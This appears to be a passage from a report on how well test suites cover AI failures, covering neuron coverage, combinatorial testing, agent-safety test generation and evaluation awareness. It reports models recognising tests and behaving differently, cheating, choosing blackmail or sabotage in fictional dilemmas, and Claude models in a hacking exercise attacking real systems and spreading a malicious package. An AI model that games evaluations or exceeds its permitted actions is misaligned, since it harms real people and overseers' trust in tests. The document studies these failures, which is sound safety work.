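The coverage scores also depend on which kinds of harm the calibration set includes. The team compared test suites of the same size that each contained two kinds of harm. When neither kind appeared in the calibration set, the average of the six coverage scores was 25% lower than when both did. A tester who tests for a new kind of harm may therefore get a lower score than one who tests only for kinds already in the calibration set.

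### Whether internal coverage finds more failures

A larger test suite usually covers more, whatever it contains, so a fair comparison has to keep the size the same. Wei and colleagues replaced some of a suite's prompts with others, so the suite stayed the same size. The table shows the change in coverage on the SorryBench and ORBench benchmarks, averaged across three models with about 7 billion parameters.

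| Replacement prompts | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | +3.3% | +11.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| Rewordings of harmful prompts | −7.0% | −8.3% | −0.6% | +6.7% |
| Harmless requests | −4.9% | −9.6% | +16.8% | +30.4% |

Replacing harmful prompts with harmless ones raised neuron coverage far more than adding successful attacks did. A team maximising neuron coverage could therefore end up with a suite that hardly tests safety. RACC's scores moved in the intended direction, but the gain from successful attacks was small on SorryBench. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the gain shrank to 0.2% on SorryBench and 4.3% on ORBench.

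Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found that adding failures, meaning inputs the model gets wrong, raises neuron coverage barely more than adding harmless noise does. On one of their measures, the language model BERT had already reached 100% before they added any failures. A test suite can therefore have complete neuron coverage without containing any failures.

To test how well coverage detects variety, researchers compared a varied set of texts with two sets made by altering a few of those texts, one the same size as the varied set and one larger. Coverage ranked the three sets in the expected order, with the varied set first, in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. Internal coverage is therefore a reasonable check for repetition.

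These experiments start with known failures and measure coverage. Testers instead need to know whether aiming for higher coverage leads to more failures. In all three studies, it led to between 1% and about a third more failures for the same number of tests.

| Study and measure | With internal coverage | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues: failures among 10,000 generated texts, one criterion | 1,604 to 1,815 | 1,589 (random edits) |
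| Ren and colleagues: the same, three criteria combined | 2,045 | 1,589 (random edits) |
| Xie and colleagues: tests that exposed a defect, LLaMA 2 | 76% | 57% (average of other methods) |
| Xie and colleagues: the same, Vicuna | 49% | 43% (average of other methods) |
| Wei and colleagues: successful attacks in the first half of the batches | 110 to 115 | 89 (neuron coverage) |

Ren and colleagues found 29% more failures with their combined criteria than with random editing, though they describe the improvement of less than five percentage points as slight. Measuring coverage added about four and a half minutes of computing time, which a team could have spent on more random edits.

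The 29% may also overstate the value of coverage. When a variant raised coverage, the guided search returned it to the queue for further editing, whereas the random search seems to have edited only the original texts, so some of the extra failures could come from repeated editing. Xie and colleagues controlled for this with a search that returned variants to the queue at random. On one set of factual questions, 60% of the control's tests exposed a defect in LLaMA 2, compared with 86% when the search used a measure of highly active neurons. In a separate check on other questions, an ordinary set of 1,000 tests already covered 99.6% of neurons by that measure. A measure can therefore guide a search well even when its percentage is too close to the maximum to distinguish test suites.

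Wei and colleagues worked with existing prompts instead of generating new ones. They took a pool in which 70% of the attacks had failed, divided it into batches, and first ran the batches that would add the most coverage. Their tables don't include a random order, but it would produce an area of about 0.5 on average under the curve of successful attacks found as testing proceeds. The RACC criteria scored 0.66 to 0.70 and neuron coverage 0.56, so both were probably better than chance. RACC's advantage over neuron coverage depended on the model. On Llama 2, one group of RACC criteria found 74 successful attacks in the first half of the batches, against 72 for neuron coverage.

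These experiments all used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the methods require access to a model's internal states. None of the three teams reports how often two prompts in the same internal cell lead to the same result. A tester would need to know this before running one and skipping the other. Researchers could measure it on open models by comparing pairs of prompts from the same cell with pairs chosen at random. If a model refuses 95% of prompts, two random prompts give the same result about 90% of the time, so pairs from the same cell would have to agree clearly more often than that to justify skipping one.

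## Whether failures come from few factors or from long combinations

Even if one test could represent its whole cell, a detailed grid would have far more cells than anyone could test. If failures depend on only a few factors, testing a small share of the cells can be enough, because each test covers many small combinations of factors at once.

### Testing every pair

In combinatorial testing, testers choose an interaction strength t, such as 2 if they expect failures to need at most two factors. They then build a covering array, which is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small example with t = 2 for a program that runs on two operating systems, two makes of processor and two internet protocols. Each entry in the table is one test and gives the protocol to use with that operating system and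 processor.

| Operating system | Intel processor | AMD processor |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | IPv4 | IPv6 |
| Linux | IPv6 | IPv4 |

These four of the eight possible configurations contain every pair of values. If the program always fails on Linux with an AMD processor, the test in the bottom right corner will expose the fault. But if it fails only on Linux with an Intel processor and IPv4, all four tests will pass.

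Covering only small combinations of factors, rather than every full combination, avoids more tests as the number of factors grows. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, which makes 10²⁰ full combinations. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 190 pairs. If every factor has v values, covering all combinations of t factors takes at least vᵗ tests, and for fixed v and t the number needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of factors. For this device, covering all pairs takes at least 10² = 100 tests, and one tool generated a set of 180 that covers them. Covering all combinations of four inputs takes at least 10,000 tests, and realistically about 20,000.

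### How many factors software failures have needed

Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many conditions must occur together to make real systems fail. Between 1999 and 2004, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and their colleagues read reports of software failures and counted the conditions each failure required. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, the count is two.

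Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws in 109 recalls of medical devices, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions to trigger it. For the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of documented failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a NASA data system and concluded that every failure in the software they reviewed involved at most four to six factors.

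Testing only pairs of factors can still miss many faults, however. In a NASA spacecraft's planning software, pairwise tests exposed more than 80% of two kinds of planning flaw but only about half of the faults in the engine and the interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, which it calls "effectively exhaustive" testing, "within reason". Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) say in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* that such suites can detect nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

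These studies may undercount long combinations. Only 109 of the 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and a failure that needs eight conditions is harder to reproduce and describe than one that needs two. But when a report on Mozilla or Apache was unclear, the researchers made cautious assumptions that may have raised the number of conditions counted for it.

Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose factors take only a few distinct values. A conversation with a language model meets neither condition very well.

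### Two million cells and 5,500 pairs

Suppose a team tests a chatbot on a grid of 50 topics, 40 personas, 20 languages, 10 tones and 5 conversation lengths. The grid has 50 × 40 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 2,000,000 cells. It has 5,500 pairs of values, which is the sum of 50 × 40 for topics and personas, 50 × 20 for topics and languages, and so on for every two factors.

Covering every pair takes at least 2,000 tests, because each test covers only one of the 2,000 combinations of topic and persona. With a good choice of languages, tones and lengths, 2,000 tests are enough. The table gives the same calculation for other interaction strengths.

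| Interaction strength | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 50 | 0.0025% |
| 2 | 5,500 | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 102,500 | at least 40,000 | at least 2% |
| 4 | 790,000 | at least 400,000 | at least 20% |
| 5 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

The team can therefore truthfully report that its 2,000 tests cover 100% of the pairs, at most 19% of the triples, or 0.1% of the cells.

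The more useful figure depends on what makes the chatbot fail. If it fails whenever somebody writes sarcastically in Welsh, the pair coverage is more useful. That failure fills 10,000 cells, and the suite is certain to test some of them, so the 0.1% is needlessly alarming. If the chatbot fails only for one particular combination of topic, persona, language, tone and length, the 0.1% is the relevant figure, because the suite has a one in 1,000 chance of including that cell. A team testing a language model usually won't know which case it faces. It can still use pair coverage to check that it hasn't missed a simple combination, but it should state the interaction strength next to the percentage. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot fails in use; that requires a random sample of real conversations.

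Choosing the tests this carefully has a limited benefit, because 2,000 cells picked at random would already contain about 83% of the pairs on average. Most of the missing pairs would combine a topic with a persona.

The guarantee for pairs also assumes that a bad combination causes a failure every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that many faults in traditional software are deterministic, so a combination that triggers one needs to appear in the tests only once. Language models, however, can respond differently to identical inputs. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2026) examined six open-source testing tools in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* and found that none had an explicit way to combine repeated runs of the same input.

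Suppose sarcasm in Welsh causes a failure 10% of the time. The combination appears in about 10 of the 2,000 tests, so the suite has roughly a 65% chance of exposing the problem. Each combination of topic and persona appears only once, so the suite has a 10% chance of exposing one that fails at the same rate.

### Evidence from language models

There is little direct evidence on how many factors it takes to make a language model fail. Researchers have used combinatorial testing to produce varied inputs for neural networks, but *TestifAI* (2026) notes that this work did not model how the factors interact. *STELLAR* (2026), a tool that searches for failures in language model applications, uses a test suite based on four-way combinations as a baseline. It compares methods by the number of failures they find, which doesn't show how many factors it took to cause each failure.

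The most informative results come from *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which tested four small models that answer questions about photographs. It altered each photograph in 20 ways and each question in 20 ways, in both cases using five kinds of change at four strengths. The changes included blur for photographs and typing errors for questions. It tried all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when only the photograph was blurred and when only the question had character errors, but answered "brown" when both changes were made.

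On two of the models, both Qwen, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed every single-change test failed under at least one combination of changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so each question that failed did so in only a few of its 400 combinations. Chance explains few of these failures, because about 90% of the failed tests failed again when Wan and Wang repeated them, while fewer than 1% of comparable passed tests changed result.

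They also checked how well small test suites find these weaknesses. They varied four factors, the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change, so 25 tests could cover every pair of values from any two factors.

| Choice of 25 combined tests | Affected Qwen questions found |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had often caused other models to fail | about 80% |

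The pairwise suite would have found any failure that two of the four factors reliably caused, so the failures on most of the remaining 43% to 47% of affected questions probably depended on three or four factors. Knowing where other models had failed was more useful than covering every pair of factors.

The number of factors behind a failure also depends on how one defines a factor. If each value combines kind and strength, as in "slight blur" or "moderate character errors", the failure that turned "black" into "brown" involves two factors, but covering all pairs takes all 400 tests. If kind and strength are separate factors, 25 tests cover all pairs, but the same failure may involve four factors. A claim that language models fail because of only a few factors therefore means little unless it specifies the factors.

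Blurred photographs and typing errors are also much simpler than the circumstances of a long conversation, and none of the four models has more than about 8 billion parameters. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) worked with text alone, but on an even narrower problem. They reordered the answers in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Four answers have 24 possible orders, and six are enough to put any three answers in every order relative to each other. For several questions, at least half of the reordered versions changed the model's choice. This shows that order matters, but not how many conditions must combine to cause a failure in ordinary use.

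A more direct study would collect several hundred failures from real use and remove one condition at a time until each failure disappeared. Researchers would have to run each version many times, because a failure might disappear by chance.

### Ten trillion orders in ten steps

An agent's behaviour can also depend on the order of its actions. An agent that calls one of 20 tools at each of 10 steps can produce 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, different sequences of calls. If each call also has 10 plausible sets of arguments, the number rises to about 10²³. Kuhn and colleagues warned that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

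Short sequences of tool calls are easier to cover. Twenty tools make 400 pairs of consecutive calls, and a 10-step run contains nine such pairs, so covering them all could take little more than 45 runs. Covering every sequence of three consecutive calls would take at least 1,000. But the agent decides which tools to call, and testers can influence it only through the task and what the tools return. Testers who cover only short sequences would also miss a failure in which the agent misreads something at step 2 and acts on it at step 9.

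Many of the 10¹³ orders make no sense, such as sending a file before finding it. Limiting an agent's tools also sharply reduces the number of orders. The refund agent with four tools has only 1,024 orders of five calls.

### Generating tests from sequences of tool calls

Another way to deal with so many sequences is to have a language model pick out those that could cause harm. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, did this in March 2026 with a system called SafeAudit. They wanted to know what unsafe behaviour could remain in an agent that had passed a safety benchmark. SafeAudit examines one environment at a time, such as an email assistant and its tools:

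1. A language model reads descriptions of the tools and writes 25 patterns of failure. Each consists of a sequence of calls, usually three to five, and a step at which something could go wrong.
2. The model turns each pattern into 20 realistic requests. It varies the user's job, the situation and how much the user leaves to the agent. This produces 500 tests.
3. For every case in an existing benchmark, a model writes a safety rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". An algorithm selects a small set of rules that together prevent all the benchmark's failures, and a person removes duplicates. In the main experiment with GPT-4o-mini, this left 7 to 20 rules per environment.
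4. The agent attempts the 500 tests while SafeAudit adds the rules to its instructions one after another. A test drops out as soon as a judge model rates the agent's behaviour as safe.

The uncovered rate is the share of tests that are still unsafe after the last rule. A matrix of risks and benchmarks marks a category as covered if any test falls in it, whereas SafeAudit checks whether the lessons from a benchmark prevent new failures.

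In one of the examples that guide the generator, a user asks the agent to forward a financial report to "the billing head". The contact search returns an outside contractor and an employee with similar titles. The agent picks the first result, the contractor, and sends confidential figures outside the company. No attacker is involved, and neither the search nor the email is dangerous on its own.

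The table shows the uncovered rate for three agents, averaged over four environments per benchmark.

| Benchmark that supplied the rules | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen, Yan and colleagues summarise this by saying that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour remains uncovered. The average over all 36 combinations of model and environment is 31%, but individual results range from 5.6% to 78%. With AgentHarm's rules, the rate stayed below 20% for every model in every environment.

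All three models are small and were already old in 2026. In another experiment, with five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, the rate was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B. Chen, Yan and colleagues think GPT-5 is better at applying a rule to situations it hasn't seen. Even GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the 60% in the table is a poor guide to current agents.

A low rate doesn't always mean an agent is careful, either. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average of the three small models, but it completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks, compared with 84% to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. It may sometimes have avoided harm because it couldn't carry out the task.

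The rate also depends heavily on how the tests are generated. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SafeAudit's tests gave an average uncovered rate of 45%, compared with 30% for tests that a model wrote from a list of risk categories and 23% for tests it wrote directly from the tool descriptions. SafeAudit instructs its generator to maximise resistance to rules and to discard patterns that simple rules would block. The uncovered rate therefore measures how often tests designed to get past rules succeed against the benchmark's rules. It doesn't measure the share of all unsafe situations that the benchmark misses, which would require a list of those situations.

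The judge adds some uncertainty because it is a small model that labels 91.5% of agent behaviour correctly, which makes its error rate about as high as the uncovered rate for GPT-5. However, a harmless test stays in the pool only if the judge mislabels it after every rule. The repeated attempts may also make the uncovered rate too low, because an agent that behaves unpredictably needs to be safe only once in up to 20 attempts for its test to leave the pool.

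SafeAudit found many failures in sequences of three to five calls, so testers can find failures without enumerating 10¹³ orders. But it mostly generated sequences of that length, so its results can't show whether longer ones cause different failures.

### Untested code around the model

Much of an agent is ordinary software. The code around the model, called the harness, passes requests to the model, reads the replies, runs the tools and controls what happens next. Testers can count the harness's lines and branches, so coverage has a fixed denominator, and NIST's finding about software failures is more likely to apply.

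*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) measured how thoroughly developers had tested the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents. It focused on the code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. The developers' tests ran 44% of the lines in this code on average, ranging from 5% to 93%. When the researchers planted faults in it, the tests detected only 34% of them on average. Many faults escaped because no test ran the altered code, but about a quarter escaped even though a test had run it.

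They also sampled 700 decision points, which are places where the code chooses between paths. A decision point counts as fully tested if the tests have produced every one of its outcomes.

| Decision points | Number | Fully tested | No outcome tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tool calls | 165 | 38% | 39% |
| Steering the agent from step to step | 98 | 14% | 63% |
| All kinds | 700 | 26% | 50% |

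Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because their explicit format lets developers easily write valid examples and vary them. The code that steers an agent often depends on state accumulated over earlier steps, which a test has to recreate. The biggest coverage gaps are therefore in the code where long combinations of conditions are most likely to matter.

The researchers then developed HarnessTester, which finds untested code and has a language model write tests for it. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the ten agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper came out. This is good evidence that coverage gaps can guide a search for faults in the harness. Of 250 known past bugs, HarnessTester found 43 and the best alternative found 2, so it still missed most of them.

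Even complete coverage of the harness would provide little evidence about the model's judgement, because developers usually replace the model with prepared replies when they test the harness. This makes the tests cheap to run and repeatable. Such a test can confirm that the harness sends an email to the address in the model's reply, but not that the model would choose the right address.

### What one combined score hides

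*AgentAssay* measures coverage of an agent's behaviour instead of its code. Its overall score combines five percentages, and a team can raise that score by dropping support for untested models.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Tools | Share of the available tools that the agent called |
| Paths | Share of an estimated number of different sequences of actions and tool calls |
| States | Number of different situations the agent reached, converted into a percentage |
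| Boundaries | Share of extreme tool inputs tried, such as zero or an empty list |
| Models | Share of the intended language models tested |

The number of possible paths is too large to serve as a denominator, so *AgentAssay* estimates it with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If the tests produced d different paths, of which f₁ appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

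d + f₁² / (2f₂).

Suppose a team observes 60 paths, 30 of them once and 10 of them twice. The estimated total is 60 + 900/20 = 105, and path coverage is 60/105, or 57%. If the next run reveals a new path, the estimate rises to about 109 and coverage falls to 56%, even though the team has learned something. If the team instead keeps repeating the same ten tasks, fewer and fewer paths will have appeared only once, and coverage will approach 100% without any new tasks. The formula estimates only how many paths the agent takes on tasks like those in the suite.

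State coverage depends on a constant that the tester chooses. It is calculated as 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different states the agent reaches and λ is the number the tester expects. If the agent reaches 100 states, coverage is 63% with λ = 100 and 86% with λ = 50. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that testers need test results to choose λ.

*AgentAssay* uses a geometric mean for the overall score instead of an ordinary average because it penalises imbalance, and a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. But it can still hide serious gaps. A team that tests 19 of an agent's 20 tools has 95% tool coverage. If the other four measures are close to 100%, the overall score is 0.95^(1/5), or about 99%, even if the untested tool is the one that makes payments. An overall score of 71% could mean 71% on every measure, or 18% on paths and nearly 100% on everything else. The five separate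 measures, together with the list of untested tools and boundaries, are therefore a better guide to what to test next.

*AgentAssay* also claims that suites with higher coverage find more faults, and cites its own experiments as confirmation. Those experiments report tokens, cost and delay, but not the number of faults found at different levels of coverage. In its later comparison of testing methods, the agents passed every test, so there were no failures for a coverage score to predict.

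## Whether adversaries, developers and models react to the tests

Test coverage relies on the assumption that testing doesn't change the conditions a system will meet. This holds for weather, which has no goal, but an attacker can seek out untested conditions. Developers and models may also react to tests.

### Five tries instead of a hundred

Suppose a grid has 100 cells. The team has tested 95 of them without finding a failure, and one of the other five fails every time. A user who picks cells at random hits the failure 1% of the time. An attacker who knows what the team tested can skip those 95 cells and needs at most five tries to find it.

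| Who is trying | Average number of tries | Most tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| User who picks cells at random | 100 | No limit |
| Attacker who never repeats a cell but doesn't know what the team tested | 50.5 | 100 |
| Attacker who knows what the team tested | 3 | 5 |

If the team tests four more cells, it has an 80% chance of finding the failure. But if the failing cell is the one left untested, coverage is 99%, random users still encounter the failure 1% of the time, and the attacker needs only one try to trigger it.

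The attacker still has an advantage if the bad cell fails only one time in ten. A random user then needs 1,000 tries on average to trigger the failure, while an attacker who cycles through the five untested cells needs about 48. Once one attacker publishes the result, others can go straight to that cell. The pᵢ in the formula for residual risk is then no longer fixed, because people change it by reacting to the tests. The proof that coverage can't bound the worst cell therefore matters most for deliberate misuse.

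Real attackers rarely know a developer's exact grid, but they can read public benchmarks. The audit by Iyer and colleagues found that none of six benchmarks tested disruption of service, which is as useful to an attacker as to a developer. Attackers may also find failures in tested cells, because a few tests can miss failures in a cell of free text.

### Training towards the test

When a model fails a test, its developers usually train it to do better, which is a large part of the purpose of testing. But the training may fix little beyond the tested cases.

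In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did one of these things in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
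|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

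Suppose there are 100 kinds of dilemma and a model misbehaves in 22% of cases of each. A suite that covers ten kinds gives an accurate estimate for all of them. If the developers then train on those ten until the rate is 1%, and the other 90 don't change, the suite's estimate is 1% while the true average is 19.9%. Coverage is 10% before and after the training, but the ten tested kinds are no longer representative of the rest.

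The examples in the last row of the table gave more encouraging results. In them, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so they look quite unlike the test. Training on them brought the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on an older version of the audits. Developers can therefore react to a failed test without spoiling it. But the quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

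Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations very different from its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### When a model recognises a test

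The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many models before their release and presents results from this work in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

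When a model recognises a test, the test covers a different condition from the one its author intended. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent deletes files carelessly. If the agent suspects a test, the run provides evidence about how it handles files under that suspicion, but users need to know how it handles them otherwise. Recognition works like an extra factor that doubles the grid of conditions, with most tests in the half where the agent suspects a test and most real use in the other half.

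If a team runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is 7.2%. This is the pessimistic reading, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it or behave the same either way, in which case all 1,000 runs count.

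How much the suspicion changes behaviour therefore matters at least as much as how common it is, and the evidence is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of the evaluation made covert harmful behaviour more common and that adding awareness made it less common. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs but barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

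Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. These findings may fit the Fable result better than they first seem to, since the added line mentioned the agent's behaviour and so revealed some of the test's purpose.

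A tester can't correct for an effect whose direction varies between models and tests. Developers could at least report the size of the effect, but they don't always. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. A tester would like a model to have what cheema calls evaluation invariance, which means that it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test.

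Models from more than one company have this problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The trend isn't uniform, however. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests or just written about them less.

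### Making the tests more realistic

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise. Petri 2.0, the January 2026 version of Anthropic's auditing tool, does this in two ways. A classifier checks each message from the auditor model before the tested model sees it, and requests a rewrite if the message looks implausible. The researchers also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that implied a lack of oversight, and making opportunities for bad behaviour appear later and less conspicuously.

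Anthropic measured the effect with ten models. The table gives the median relative drop in how often Claude models said they were being tested.

| Measure | Drop in stated awareness |
|---|---|
| Revised seeds | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If a model had mentioned a test in 60% of conversations, a drop of 47.3% would still leave it mentioning one in 32%. The figures also count only awareness that a model puts into words. Anthropic expects the measures to reduce unspoken awareness too but has no concrete evidence of how much.

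Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed without changing what it tests. For example, a scenario about misusing unusual authority has to give the model that authority, which may itself look suspicious. Other clues, such as an implausible user or an inconsistent tool result, are only flaws in the set-up.

Most models misbehaved at about the same rate in the more realistic tests. This is mildly reassuring, because models that had behaved well only because they recognised the test should have behaved worse once they recognised it less often. But several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them never noticed the subtler opportunities. A coverage count would mark such a scenario as tested even though the model never faced the choice it was meant to test.

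### Told it was a simulation, connected to the internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a condition that nobody had listed. Anthropic had asked Claude models to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional network, a common test of hacking ability. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and in four incidents they broke into real systems.

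Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. An unreleased research model stopped once it identified its surroundings as real, but it usually carried on in reruns. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

These events were rare. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of a thousand runs would almost certainly have contained none.

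Could any list of conditions have included this one? Each ingredient is easy to write down afterwards:

- The instructions say that there is no internet access.
- The internet is in fact reachable.
- Nobody has specified which systems the model may attack.
- The exercise has no solution within its intended limits.
- Some signs suggest a simulation and others suggest the real world.

As yes-or-no factors, these make only 32 cells, so a team could test them all. But a careful team might well have excluded the combination "no internet access according to the instructions, internet reachable" because it looks impossible, much as Stefani and colleagues shrank their aircraft grid by removing combinations that couldn't lead to a conflict. That would remove eight of the 32 cells, including the one that occurred. The combination existed only because somebody made a mistake, and people don't usually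 include their own possible mistakes when they list operating conditions.

A more general entry, such as "the model has false information about its environment", would have covered the incidents, and it is a plausible one to include. UK AISI had a similar accident when a configuration error made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. But an entry that broad has too many variants to test them all, and a team could have marked it as covered after testing only a wrong date or a missing file.

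A list of risks would have anticipated the incidents better than a list of conditions, but not well enough. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Earlier tests had already found milder forms of both, so a list of risks would have included them. But Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no intended solution.

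Even a condition that evaluators have listed can cause problems. In a separate test by UK AISI, the evaluators had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 still went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Testing the missing condition afterwards

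Anthropic has since added the missing condition to its tests by building a realistic but simulated internet and a hacking exercise that a model can't solve within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

However, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake. The new test therefore may not sample the condition that caused the incidents, in which models mistook real situations for fake ones. Testers can't remove this difference without risking real damage. The simulated auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often such behaviour would happen in use.

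XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models did better after the AISI incident. The reason could be improved training, or the models could be recognising the tests.

Evaluators have good reason not to accept "it thought it was a simulation" as an excuse. When researchers edited the record of the original incident to make the real internet more obvious, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions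 a simulation.

The belief may come partly from training. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume, when unsure, that it is in one.

### Secret tests and changing tests

Held-back tests, which developers neither train on nor publish, have the clearest evidence as a protection against training towards the test. Without the separate audits in the study by Kutasov and colleagues, the drop from 22% to about 1% would have looked like a general improvement. Anthropic's measure of biased reasoning is another example. The newest models averaged about 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, while Mythos 5 averaged about 4. This improvement is more convincing because, until the incidents, Anthropic had not been following the behaviour closely or measuring it during training.

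A held-back test loses this value as developers act on its results. Secrecy also gives only modest protection against attackers. In the grid of 100 cells, hiding the list of tested cells raises the average number of tries an attacker needs from 3 to 50.5, and an automated tool can easily make 50 tries. Secrecy does not prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested either.

There is a good argument for changing the suite, but less direct evidence. If a team tests the same 95 of 100 cells before every release, it never tests the other five. If it draws 95 cells at random each time, a cell that always fails has a 5% chance of being missed in one round and a 0.25% chance of being missed in two. This calculation applies only to failures that are on the grid. Anthropic's new hacking exercise shows that teams do extend their suites after an incident, but it doesn't show how many future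 incidents this prevents.

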